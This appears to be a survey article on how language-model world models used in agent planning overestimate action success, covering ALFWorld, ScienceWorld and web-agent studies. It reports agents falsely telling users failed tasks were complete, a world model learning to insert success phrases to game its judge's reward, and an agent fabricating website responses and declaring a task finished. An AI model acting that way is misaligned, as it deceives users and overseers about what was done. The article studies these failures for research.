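# Overestimated action success in language-model world models used for agent planning

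## How a language model predicts the results of an agent's actions

Language-model agents carry out tasks by sending actions to an environment, such as a web browser, a desktop computer or a simulated house, and reading the results. Some agents plan by having a language model predict the result of each of several possible actions, then taking the action whose predicted result looks best. A language model used this way is called a world model. The agent's choice depends on these predictions, which sometimes show an action succeeding when it would fail.

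In one case from ALFWorld, a text game set in simulated homes, an agent had to put two soap bottles in a cart. Its next action was to take the second bottle from a garbage can. The world model predicted, "You pick up the soapbottle 2 from the garbagecan 1." The environment returned "Nothing happens." An agent that relied on the prediction would have gone to the cart without the second bottle. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the case but does not identify the requirement that the action violated. The agent was probably already holding something, because an ALFWorld agent can hold only one object at a time.

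### The planning loop

Strictly, the state of an environment is everything true of it at a given moment, and the agent sees only part of that, an observation $o_t$. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore distinguishes the two. But a language-model agent works from text, so its state $s_t$ usually means the text of all the observations and actions it has accumulated by step $t$, in order. An action $a_t$ is a short command. A hat marks a prediction, so $o_{t+1}$ is what the environment returns after the action and $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is what the world model predicted. If a model predicts the whole next state, its prediction is $\hat{s}_{t+1}$.

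One turn of the loop then goes like this:

1. The policy, meaning the model that proposes actions, reads the state and the goal $g$ and samples several candidates $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(K)}$.
2. For each candidate, the world model $W$ predicts the next observation, $\hat{o}^{(k)} \sim W(\cdot \mid s_t, a^{(k)})$.
3. The judge $J$ scores each predicted result by how much closer it seems to bring the goal.
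4. The agent executes the candidate with the highest score, reads the real $o_{t+1}$, adds both to its state and starts again.

The choice itself fits on one line:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a^{(k)}} J\big(g, \hat{o}^{(k)}\big)$$

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same rule for web agents, which cannot always undo a real click. Nothing outside the models changes until step 4, which is also the first point at which a false prediction can be detected. By then the agent has already taken the action. Some planners look further ahead by chaining predictions into a rollout, in which each predicted result is the starting point for the next prediction. No real observations are available during a rollout to correct errors.

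*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the loop helps on 274 ALFWorld games. The policy sampled four candidate actions at every step. Executing a single sample won 54.4% of the games, and a majority vote over the four won 56.9%. Adding a world model and a critic, a network that estimates the probability of eventual success from a given state, raised success to 61.7% with an untrained world model and 66.4% with one trained on ALFWorld transitions. When each candidate was instead run in a copy of the real game, so that the critic scored true results, success reached 70.4%. Prediction errors therefore lowered the trained version's success rate by about four points. The remaining losses have other causes, since perfect prediction of one step cannot correct for a policy that proposes four bad actions or a critic that ranks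 them badly.

These figures come from tests in which the policy and the world model both received a list of the actions the game would currently accept, so the world model had much less opportunity to predict success for an action that fails.

One model can fill all three roles. Zhu points out that a policy and a world model are two conditional predictions from one joint distribution over actions and observations. The policy predicts an action given the history, and the world model predicts an observation given the history and an action. A language model can make either prediction, depending on the text it is given to continue. Gao and colleagues built the policy, world model and critic on one small base model, with a separate set of added weights for each. Other systems change only the prompt. This is convenient and takes few resources, but the model may well overlook the same rule both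 when it proposes an action and when it predicts the result.

### Where the idea comes from

Planning inside a learned model is much older than language models. It is part of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how its environment responds to actions and uses that knowledge to choose or practise actions. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, is an early example. After every real step, Dyna used the result to update both its action values and its model of the environment, then practised on transitions that the model generated. This practice meant it needed fewer real steps. In a maze problem in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Dyna needed 62,000 real steps to reach an optimal policy, while Q-learning, which has no model, needed 531,000, though Dyna did about six times as much computing.

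According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Sutton stated that the learned model may often be incorrect, but held that planning with it could still be useful as long as simulated experience required fewer resources than real experience. Dyna learned its model from the environment in which the agent had to act. Many language-model planners instead use a pretrained model as the world model without further training, often with a tree search on top. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this approach from training the model on feedback from the world. The pretrained model's predictions are based on text from outside the agent's environment, plus whatever the prompt contains.

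An early system of this sort was Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. They gave one language model, LLaMA-33B, two prompts. With the prompt $c$ it proposed an action, $a_t \sim p(a \mid s_t, c)$, and with the prompt $c'$ it described the state that would follow, $s_{t+1} \sim p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, c')$. The same model also produced some of the scores, including the probability of "Yes" as the next word when asked whether a reasoning step was correct. A later survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), lists RAP's evaluator as the policy model reused. Hao and colleagues used these predictions and scores in Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of predicted states, mostly explores branches that have scored well while still trying neglected ones, and passes the scores back up to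 the actions that led to those states.

In Blocksworld, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order. RAP solved 64% of the problems that took two, four or six moves. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps without predicting states, failed almost completely.

That was a striking result in 2023, but it involved very little of the problem at issue here. Hao and colleagues generated the candidate moves from the rules of Blocksworld, so the search considered only moves that were valid in the arrangement of blocks it was tracking. The language model never had to notice that a block lay under another one and could not be picked up. It had only to work out where the blocks would be afterwards. (A mistake in the tracked arrangement could still let an impossible move through.)

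### Preconditions and effects

Formal planning has an exact account of when an action works. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench*, a set of reasoning tests that they built from formal planning problems, give the standard version. Here a state $s$ is a set of facts. Each action $a$ has preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, which are facts that must hold for it to work, and effects, which are the facts it adds, $\mathrm{add}(a)$, and the facts it deletes, $\mathrm{del}(a)$. The action applies only if $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, that is, only if every precondition is among the facts that hold in the current state. In that case the next state is

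$$s' = \big(s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)\big) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

and everything the action does not mention stays as it was. A goal is also a set of facts, and a state meets the goal if it contains all of them. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each applies in the state left by the one before, and the last state meets the goal.

Taking a bottle from a garbage can would have roughly three preconditions: the agent is at the can, the bottle is in the can, and the agent's hand is empty. After the action, the agent holds the bottle, the bottle is no longer in the can, and the hand is no longer empty. If any precondition is not met, none of these effects occur.

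The formula does not define what happens when an agent tries an action that does not apply, but an interactive environment has to return something. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) defines its game's dynamics in the same formal planning language that Kokel and colleagues use, and its game returns "Nothing happens" for failed actions and for actions that change nothing. Such an attempt is a no-op, meaning that it leaves the state unchanged. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the message does not help agents find the cause, because it is the same for a command that the game cannot parse and for an attempt to pick up a second object while holding one. Even the best agents in its tests failed to infer from the message that they could hold only one object at a time.

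A world model must therefore predict whether an action can happen and, if so, what it changes. *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate model for each task. In early experiments with GPT-4, which they used to generate the training data, Xie and colleagues found that it could state the preconditions and effects of actions but did not necessarily apply them when it wrote a plan. Most planning agents combine both tasks in a single question, something like "what will the agent see next?" A model can then describe the effects of picking up a bottle fluently and correctly without checking whether the agent's hand is free.

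### Three different errors

The soap bottle example is a missed failure, in which the world model predicts that an action will work but it fails. Two other errors look similar but need separate treatment.

A wrong effect is an error in predicting the result of an action that does work. For example, the world model correctly predicts that a drawer will open, but predicts a spoon inside when the drawer contains a knife. Gao and colleagues' trained model made this error often and the other kinds rarely. Its predictions matched the real text exactly in 99.7% of cases where the observation followed from what the agent had already seen, but in only 26% of cases where the action revealed objects that were new to the agent. Much of the remaining 74% was unavoidable, because no model has access to the contents of an unopened drawer. Missing these objects still affects planning. When Gao and colleagues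 gave the judge true observations with the newly revealed objects removed, success fell from 70.4% to 59.1%. Wrong effects don't necessarily make actions look more successful than they are, but they would if a model kept predicting that the next drawer held the missing object.

A false goal judgement is an error by the judge, which counts a task as done when it is not, even if the result it was given is accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) sorts such errors on phone tasks into three groups: the final screen only resembles the right one, only part of the task is complete, or the agent ignored a condition such as "nearest" or "cheapest".

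Agents make the same mistake about their own finished work. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted how often agents that had failed a customer-service task told the customer that everything was done. This happened in 45% of failed airline tasks, 47% of failed retail tasks, and 3% of failed telecom support tasks, where a simulated user could check the state independently. Advani uses the term "false success" for these claims, which agents make after acting and with the real tool outputs available, rather than for predictions made beforehand.

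One error can also cause others. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that the agent now holds the bottle, and the judge gives that prediction a high score. The score is reasonable given the prediction, since holding the bottle would be progress. Replacing the judge would not fix the error, and every later step in a rollout would assume that the agent has the bottle. Kokel and colleagues' ACPBench tests the abilities separately, with one task on whether an action applies, one on what it changes, and one on whether a whole sequence of actions is a plan. In the last task, a sequence that stops at an inapplicable action has a different correct answer from one that runs to the end but misses the goal.

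### Counting false predictions of success

For missed failures the natural measure is the false success rate, the share of really failing actions for which the model predicted success:

$$\text{false success rate} = \frac{\text{failing actions with predicted success}}{\text{all failing actions}}$$

A second measure, success inflation, is the predicted success rate minus the actual success rate over the same actions. Both measures work for whole plans as well as single actions.

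Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, can be high even when the false success rate is also high. In a set of 100 actions, 90 work and 10 fail. A model predicts success for all 90 that work and for 7 of the 10 that fail. It is right 93 times, so its accuracy is 93%, but its false success rate is 70%. It predicts 97 successes, but only 90 actions work, so its success inflation is 7 percentage points. The table compares this model with three others on the same 100 actions.

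| Predictions | Accuracy | False success rate | Success inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all 90 working actions, misses 7 failures | 93% | 70% | +7 points |
| Success every time | 90% | 100% | +10 points |
| Catches all 10 failures, rejects 7 working actions | 93% | 0% | −7 points |
| Misses 5 failures, rejects 5 working actions | 90% | 50% | 0 points |

The model with 93% accuracy is only three points better than a rule that always predicts success. Another model with the same accuracy has the opposite fault. It catches every failure but wrongly predicts that some successful actions will fail. The last row shows that success inflation can be zero even when a model misses half of all failures, because errors in the two directions cancel out. An agent that wants to avoid wasted or harmful actions consults a world model mainly to identify the ten failures, but they count for only a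 tenth of the accuracy score.

A world model's tendency to overestimate success is harder to detect from its accuracy when the agent's actions rarely fail. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent running on the model Gemma-4-26B without a world model. The environment accepted 72% of its actions as valid in ALFWorld and 36% in ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments. Suppose a world model predicts every accepted action correctly and has a 70% false success rate in both games. Its accuracy would be about 80% in ALFWorld and 55% in ScienceWorld, and its success inflation would be about 20 and 45 points, respectively.

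A low false success rate doesn't prove that a model is good, because a model can reach zero by predicting failure for everything. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same problem in robot world models, which predict camera images and success scores rather than text. It measures "value optimism", which is similar to the false success rate and is the share of verified failures to which the model gives a success score above 0.5. On one set of simulated tasks, a released model had a value optimism of 79%. On another set the figure was only 2.5%, but the model also scored 99.7% of the action sequences that had really succeeded as failures.

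## Predicting the next page in web and computer-use agents

When an action fails in ALFWorld, the game returns a fixed sentence, but websites have no standard response to a failed action. After a failed click, a site may show a red message under a form, open a login page, or leave the screen unchanged. A web world model has to predict failure however the site shows it, working from a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's elements.

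Pages are also long, and one action usually changes only a small part of them. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2024) reports that the average accessibility tree is about 4,000 tokens long and that most of it stays the same after an action. Designers therefore tend to ask the world model only for what will change. This shortens the output, but the question assumes that something will change, which can lead the model to predict a change when there is none.

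### WebDreamer

WebDreamer, which Gu and colleagues released in November 2024, needs no training in its basic form. The language model GPT-4o proposes actions, predicts their results and scores them. When it serves as the world model, it receives a screenshot, any earlier actions with their effects, and the next action. Gu and colleagues ask it to describe in as much detail as possible the "new changes that will occur" on the page, such as elements that appear, disappear or change their content. The model could answer that nothing will happen, but the prompt never mentions this possibility.

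The judge receives the goal, the current page and the predicted changes, and scores the task as complete (1.0), on the right track (0.5) or neither (0). WebDreamer averages these scores over several simulations. In the judge's prompt, Gu and colleagues warn that predicted changes "may not actually be faithful to the real website interactions", for example because a proposed action is not available on a real site. They add that unreasonable changes probably mean failure.

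Without the warning, a judge might treat the predicted changes as a record of what had happened. The warning helps the judge reject far-fetched predictions, but not plausible ones that are wrong. If the world model predicts that clicking "Add to Cart" will raise the cart count from 0 to 1, the judge has no basis for rejecting the prediction, even if the item is out of stock.

With single-step predictions, WebDreamer still outperformed an agent that acted without planning, completing 37 of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark on live websites, compared with 26. The advantage shrank when Gu and colleagues extended the rollouts to two and three steps. They found that, during simulation, the policy kept proposing actions that suited the task even when the predicted page didn't offer them. Rollouts that began with quite different clicks then all appeared "somewhat correct", and the scores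 no longer separated them well.

Gu and colleagues observed that prediction errors made poor first clicks look better than they were, but did not count how often this happened. Few other observations in the web literature show whether prediction errors make actions look better or worse.

Gu and colleagues also trained a smaller world model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million interactions collected by a program that randomly explored web pages. A larger model compared the screenshots before and after each action and described the difference. Gu and colleagues removed failed interactions before training, so Dreamer-7B had few examples of failed clicks to learn from. This is an ordinary cleaning step, and faults in the collecting program may have caused many of the failures.

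The test for choosing among versions of Dreamer-7B has a related gap because it counts ties as right. It compares the correct action at a given page with other actions that led to failed attempts, and the correct action only has to score at least as high. Dreamer-7B got 88.5% of these pairs right and GPT-4o 87.1%, but a world model that made every action look equally promising would get 100%.

### The World-Model-Augmented agent

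Chae and colleagues published their World-Model-Augmented agent in October 2024. They first tested whether language models could predict web pages. They used WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and similar services. For 100 tasks, human annotators recorded a correct action and the page that followed it. The researchers then gave a model the page before the action, the action, and two candidates for the next page. One was the true page and the other was the most similarly worded wrong page from the same session.

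Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked the true next page from two options 54.75% of the time on average. Guessing would give 50%, and people did far better, so the models evidently had a poor grasp of what their actions would do. The test cannot show whether they overestimate success, though, because it included only correct actions that led to a recorded next page, and a model that never predicts failure would not be penalized.

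Chae and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, to predict how an action would change a web page. They recorded about 14,000 steps of an agent working in WebArena. For each step, an algorithm matched the elements of the pages before and after the action and listed what the action had added, deleted or updated. A language model turned this list into a short description, and Llama was trained to produce that description from the user's goal, the current page and the action.

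Including the user's goal in the world model's input is odd, because a website responds to the click without access to what the user hopes to achieve. A model given the goal can fill gaps in its prediction with whatever would satisfy that goal. WebDreamer's prompt for the world model leaves the goal out. Chae and colleagues did not test whether including the goal made a difference.

Training the world model helped. On 200 WebArena tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the policy, the agent completed 44 with the trained model. It completed 35 when GPT-4o-mini was prompted to predict the next page, about the same as the 36 it completed when the judge scored actions without predictions.

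To see what still went wrong, Chae and colleagues took 50 of the trained model's wrong predictions and sorted them by hand:

| Type of error | Share of the 50 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content that should not be there | 42% | Products that the store does not sell |
| Poor understanding of how page elements work | 26% | Search results predicted although old text was still in the search box |
| Correct but too vague | 24% | "Various order-related functionalities" |
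| Other | 8% | A page that lies several steps further on |

The search box example is a clear case of a missed precondition, because the box had to be empty before the agent typed. The agent entered "restaurants near CMU Posner Hall" without deleting an earlier query, so the site received both texts run together, but the world model still predicted the desired results. This is the same kind of error as predicting that an agent can pick up a second soap bottle when its hand is already full.

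The table doesn't measure how often the model falsely predicts success. Chae and colleagues chose the 50 predictions because they were wrong, so the shares are not error rates, and they sorted the predictions by type of mistake, not by whether they overstated or understated an action's success. The 12 vague predictions probably don't overstate success, but any of the other 38 could. A list of made-up products makes a search look successful if it includes the wanted item, and a page from several steps ahead implies that the agent has already completed the steps in between. But if the made-up products are irrelevant, a good action would look useless.

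Another measure, coverage, is the share of sentences in the true description that the prediction contains. The trained model reached 43%, against 34% for GPT-4o. Coverage penalises only omissions, so a model can add a false "your order is confirmed" to an otherwise good prediction without lowering its score.

### One click through the loop

Suppose an agent has to buy a blue rain jacket in size M and is on the jacket's product page. The policy proposes three actions: click "Add to Cart", open the size guide, or scroll down to the reviews. The world model predicts that clicking "Add to Cart" will bring up a confirmation and raise the cart count to 1. The judge scores this outcome as on the right track and scores the other two actions lower, so the agent clicks "Add to Cart". Four ordinary conditions could make the prediction false.

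| What is wrong | What the site really does | Evidence before the click |
|---|---|---|
| The page has no "Add to Cart" button | Nothing, since there is nothing to click | The list of elements on the page |
| The agent has not chosen a size | Keeps the page and asks for a size | A size menu that still reads "Select" |
| The shop requires a login | Opens a login page | At most a "Sign in" link, which shops that sell to guests also have |
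| Size M is out of stock | Shows an error after checking its inventory | Often none |

A program can catch the missing button without a world model by checking the proposed action against the page's elements, but this works only for the first step. In a longer rollout, the second page is a prediction, often a few sentences about what changed, and there is no complete list of elements to check against. At these later steps, Gu and colleagues saw the policy propose actions that the page did not offer.

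The empty size menu is visible, but the world model must connect it to a button elsewhere on the page, which is the same kind of inference that failed with the search box. Prompting the model to describe changes directs its attention to the button's effects, while the menu only affects whether those effects will occur.

The login and the stock level are different because those facts are on the shop's server, so no world model could reliably predict these failures from the page. At best, it could give a probability. WebDreamer's format has no place for one, although repeated simulations could in principle split between success and failure. If 5% of such clicks fail, "the item is added to the cart" is the most likely single outcome and a reasonable prediction, but it is wrong for the 5% of clicks where a warning would have been useful.

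The world model can produce the same sentence in all four cases, so the judge can give the same score. Some designs, such as the one in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), send the judge's criticism back to the policy to get a better proposal. They also depend on that sentence, because a judge can hardly criticise a problem that the world model has not predicted.

### From the next page to the whole procedure

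A year after the first two systems, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, tested separately the abilities that a world model for computer use needs. They ran three probes on three models, using material from WebArena and from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop programs. They then built the R-WoM agent, which gives the world model tutorials to read.

The first repeats Chae and colleagues' test, with 100 choices between a true next page and a similarly worded one. In the second, a model writes a full plan for a task, and a language-model judge checks it against a tutorial for the software. In the third, a model sees two sequences of real pages, one from a successful attempt at a task and one from a failed attempt, and picks the more promising one.

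| Model | Next page (100 choices) | Full plan, no tutorial (40 plans) | Full plan, with tutorials | Promising stretch (98 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 50% | 90% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 55% | 85% | 86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% | 65% | 95% | 87% |

Mei and colleagues conclude that models identify the next state well but that their performance falls rapidly over full procedures. The first finding should be treated with caution, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81% in their test but close to chance in a test of nearly the same design by Chae and colleagues. The choice of pages, the wording of the prompt or the version of the model could explain the gap. Whatever the reason, the score depends heavily on details of the set-up, so neither result is a stable estimate of how well a model predicts pages.

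The fall from about 80% to between 50% and 65% is also hard to interpret, because guessing would score 50% on the first probe and almost zero on the second, where the model must write a whole plan. The difference therefore does not measure how fast accuracy decays with each further step.

Mei and colleagues' agent tests provide better evidence for decay. When they varied rollout length from one step to four, WebDreamer improved at first, levelled off and got worse beyond two steps. R-WoM, which uses tutorials, improved up to three steps.

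None of the probes measures false success. Mei and colleagues took next-page choices from both successful and failed attempts, so some of the actions may have done nothing, but they did not report results for those actions separately. The planning probe does not execute the plans. Its judge rejects a plan if a step that the tutorial covers has the wrong label, location or method, so a rejected plan might still work by another route, and an accepted one might be blocked by a login page. Part of the large gain from tutorials also comes from the scoring, because the judge checks for agreement with a tutorial and the model now has tutorials to copy from.

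The probe with two stretches of pages is the only one built around failure. In one pair, an agent on a forum site gets stuck trying to select "books" as a type of forum, while another opens the books forum and fills in the form for a new post. The models usually recognised which attempt was making no progress, but they were shown real pages, where this was visible. To plan well, a world model must predict the lack of progress before the click, and this probe doesn't test that ability.

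Some designers have since addressed this problem in the prompt. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) revises R-WoM's prompt to tell the model to write "effect uncertain" instead of assuming success, and to predict no visible change for an action that has already failed on the same target.

### Scores for predicted pages

Later systems train the world model on far more data and grade its predictions directly. In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-oss-120b to describe page changes. The model then applies its description to the current page to produce a complete predicted page, a step it was not specifically trained for. Ding and colleagues used the model as a practice environment for web agents.

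They graded two groups of actions separately. When an action changed only part of the page, such as by opening a menu, the predicted description matched the reference in 97% of cases. In the second group, about 36% of the data, the action led to a substantially different page. An exact match means little for a whole new page, so GPT-5 graded each prediction from 0 to 1 on four points: whether the model correctly interpreted the action, whether its reasoning about cause and effect was valid, whether it predicted the right page, and whether it avoided inventing content. The average total was 3.4 out of 4, and about 12% of the predictions were completely wrong.

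These results are far better than any from 2024. They imply that roughly 6% of all predictions were badly wrong (3% of the first group and 12% of the second). If these errors occurred independently at each step, about a quarter of five-step rollouts, the longest Ding and colleagues allowed, would contain at least one.

The results are much less informative about failed actions. Ding and colleagues removed invalid actions and inconsistent transitions from their data and do not report how many failed actions remained in the test. If 3% of the actions in the first group had failed, a model that always predicted success could reach 97% while missing every failure. The four-point grade has a similar weakness. If a click on "My Orders" opens a login page, a model that correctly understands the click and reasons sensibly about it, but predicts an orders page, could lose one or two points out of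 four. A prediction with the wrong products on an otherwise correct page could get the same total.

Actions without effect are common enough in practice for this to matter. *BrowserForge* (2026) classed 29% of an agent's runs as click loops, in which the agent clicked the same spot at least four times while the page did not change. Stronger agents waste fewer actions, which makes the remaining failures harder to see in an average. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) measured how often each type of action made progress on desktop tasks. For clicks the figure was 86.3% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 92.5% with its successor. (A click that makes no progress may still change something on the screen, so the remaining 7.5% did not necessarily all fail.)

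The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes the broadest test so far, with 2,170 predictions across seven kinds of environment, including web pages and desktop systems. GPT-5.2 compares each predicted observation with the real one and grades it on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. A world model's score is its average grade, rescaled to 0 to 100.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best web score, 54.7. GPT-5.4 scored 51.8, and the larger of the Qwen Team's two specially trained world models scored 51.0. Desktop scores were higher, up to 70.2. The Qwen Team picked the harder steps for the web and desktop parts, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the models predict the result of a typical click. They do show that even strong models cannot yet reproduce a difficult web page faithfully.

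Because the judge has the real page, it can detect when a model predicts a confirmation but the site returned an error. But the score is an average of five grades, so a prediction with the lowest grade for factuality and the highest for everything else would still get 4.2 out of 5. The factuality grade also falls for a wrong price, not just for a wrong outcome.

The Qwen Team's data filtering bears more directly on false success. For web, phone and desktop data, the team removed every step in which the screen showed no effective change. They attribute most such steps to slow systems and networks, and were concerned that the model would learn to copy the previous screen whatever the action. That danger is real, but the filter, as described, also removes steps in which the action itself had no effect, such as a click on a dead button. The team's models therefore learned from web data in which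 nearly every action does something, as Dreamer-7B and DynaWeb's model probably did.

In the last stage of training, a language-model judge rewarded the model for good predictions. The model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" because they raised its score regardless of what the real environment had returned. The Qwen Team countered this with program-based checks for part of the data and stricter instructions to the judge.

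### Buttons that do not exist

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, measured how often an agent chose actions that were unavailable on the page. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, as an agent on live websites. At every step they gave it a list of the available actions and told it, in capital letters, to choose only from the list. Over 300 episodes the agent produced 2,071 actions, and 32.6% were not on the list.

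One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's site. The model tried to type into a search field that was not among the available actions. The "Shop" link at the top of the page would have been a valid choice. The invented elements typically had labels such as Search, Find or Explore, which described what the model was trying to do.

Aghzal and colleagues also decoded the model's intermediate layers into words just before it named an element. The later layers decoded to these generic labels when the model was about to invent an element, and to words from the page when it was about to choose a valid one. A simple classifier could tell the two cases apart fairly well from the model's internal state before it had written anything (an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). So the model often seems to select a strategy, such as searching, and then name an element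 that fits it.

A further test removed the model's chosen action from the list of valid actions and reran the step. The model then produced an action that was not on the list in 38% of cases and switched to an available one in the rest.

The 32.6% is the rate at which a policy proposed invalid actions, not a false success rate, because the model was not asked to predict what would happen after the click. Any action that does not appear in the list counts as invented, so the rate may include miscopied element names. It also comes from one small model, although Aghzal found in earlier work that even frontier models sometimes invent page elements.

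The finding matters for world models because the same language model often serves as both policy and world model. Suppose the policy proposes using a search box that is not on the page. If the world model is then asked what the action will change, it can predict failure only by contradicting the premise of the question. A real browser would return an error at this point, but a rollout has no browser, so the world model can go on to predict results for a search that could not have happened.

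Agents sometimes generate such a rollout without being asked. *WebFovea* (2026) reports a web agent whose model occasionally wrote the rest of the episode in a single reply, including fake responses from the website and a final action declaring the task finished. In one case, the agent submitted an answer at the first step without having seen the data.

### The missing measurement

A search of papers posted since June 2025 found no study that measures the false success rate of a world model on real web actions. Most of the web evidence therefore shows that predictions are often wrong, but not whether they overestimate or underestimate success. The exceptions are individual cases, such as the search box, and Gu and colleagues' observation about longer rollouts.

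The closest large-scale evidence comes from agents' own reports after acting. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder and classified the failed runs. In 1,454 of these, the agent ended the run as finished, with words such as "saved" or "submitted" in its final reasoning, although a required change was missing. In another 433, it ended the run without such words. These agents misjudged the outcome even though they had seen the real pages. Models that make this mistake about real pages probably sometimes make it about predicted pages too, but the study did not test predictions.

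The measurement would not be difficult. An ordinary agent executes only the action that looked best, so its logs contain no true outcome for the actions it rejected. A researcher would have to execute all the candidates from the same starting page, record which of them took effect, keep the failed clicks in the data, and compare the results with the world model's predictions. This is possible on test sites, though not on live shops. The tree-search agent that Gu and colleagues used for comparison already works this way on copies of websites, where it resets the site and repeats its earlier steps before trying another branch.

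## Missed preconditions in household and text environments

ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens." to every failed action, which does not help agents but lets researchers identify failures automatically. A program can search the game's log for that reply and label each action taken in the game as failed or not. Comparing those labels with a world model's predictions would give the model's false success rate.

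The labels need some care, because the message "Nothing happens" also follows redundant actions. In an example from *RewardFlow* (2026), an agent goes to cabinet 1, issues the same command again and gets this message. A world model that predicts a second arrival at the cabinet has made a harmless mistake, but the labels would treat it the same as predicting a successful pickup with a full hand. The agent instructions in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) also omit this distinction, stating only that the message means the previous action was invalid.

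ScienceWorld's replies are more specific. "No known action matches that input" means the game could not interpret the command. If an agent tries to connect a battery to a switch without naming the terminals, the game returns a message that connections must specify points of contact. A researcher would need a list of failure messages instead of one, but could then separate badly worded commands from those that break some other rule.

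Labelling the predictions is harder, because a world model can describe the same failure in many ways. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemma-4-26B, given no examples, reproduced the game's next message word for word in only 3.6% of ALFWorld steps and 0.4% of ScienceWorld steps. A program that searched the predictions for the exact failure message would probably miss most predicted failures. A person or another language model would have to make the simple judgement of whether each prediction describes the action succeeding.

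A search found no study that reports a false success rate for either game. The published evidence consists of individual cases, several large counts of a related error, and one rate from other kinds of text environments.

### Two commands that failed

The soap bottle case came from the world model in WorldEvolver, a system by Zhang and colleagues that stores every action the agent has executed along with its result. When the agent proposes a new action, the system retrieves the five stored actions with the most similar wording and adds them to the world model's prompt.

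For "take soapbottle 2 from garbagecan 1", the closest match was "take soapbottle 1 from shelf 1", which had worked. The next was the agent's arrival at the garbage can, where it saw the second bottle. These memories were accurate and relevant, and they made the pickup look likely to succeed. But the top match may also explain why it failed. If the agent had taken the first bottle earlier in the same game and not put it down, its hand was full. The world model would then have copied the pattern of a successful pickup from the very event that made another pickup impossible. (Zhang and colleagues do not state whether the memory came from the same game.)

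The published prompt gives the world model the goal, the current observation, the proposed action and the retrieved memories. In ALFWorld, the observation at a garbage can lists the can's contents but not what the agent is holding, which the agent has to check with a separate inventory command. The world model may therefore not have had this information. Missing information is much easier to fix than a failure to use information the model already has.

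The other case is from a ScienceWorld task about whether an unknown substance conducts electricity. The agent proposed "connect green light bulb anode to switch cathode using yellow wire". The world model predicted that the wire would connect the two, but the game returned "No known action matches that input."

This time the retrieved commands included failures. Two of the five had made a connection, and the game had rejected the other three for not naming the terminals. The new command named both terminals, so it avoided that fault. Unlike all five, however, it included the phrase "using yellow wire", which is probably why the game could not interpret it. Strictly speaking, this is not a missed precondition, because the connection might have been possible with different wording. A person who had never played the game would probably have made the same prediction.

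Zhang and colleagues present both cases as representative failures of retrieval but do not count how often such failures occur. Across different set-ups, acceptance rates for the agents' own actions ranged from 69% to 84% in ALFWorld and from 27% to 43% in ScienceWorld. These rates describe the policy's choices rather than the world model's predictions.

### Proposing an action and predicting its result

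A planning agent is misled only if the policy proposes an action that cannot work and the world model predicts that it will, since an accurate world model would predict the failure. Even when one language model plays both roles, the rate of one error is not necessarily a good estimate of the rate of the other.

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to predict the next observation in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, rewarding predictions that resembled the real observation. In one control condition, they compared each prediction with a real observation from a different step, so the model learned the wrong content. In another, they assigned rewards at random. They tested each version on 1,200 new transitions, using a language model to judge whether the predictions were right, and separately had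 each version play the games without a list of valid actions.

| Training | Correct predictions, ALFWorld | Failed actions, ALFWorld | Correct predictions, ScienceWorld | Failed actions, ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 98% | 37% | 86% |
| True observations | 57% | 65% | 72% | 76% |
| Mismatched observations | 27% | 50% | 10% | 71% |
| Random rewards | 53% | 56% | 34% | 69% |

The version trained on mismatched observations was by far the worst predictor, but fewer of its actions failed than those of the best predictor. In ScienceWorld, training on true observations nearly doubled prediction accuracy, but three quarters of that version's actions still failed. Failed actions here include commands the game could not interpret, which may account for much of the 98%. Even so, Che and colleagues' results show that a world model's quality cannot be judged by how many bad actions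 the same model proposes.

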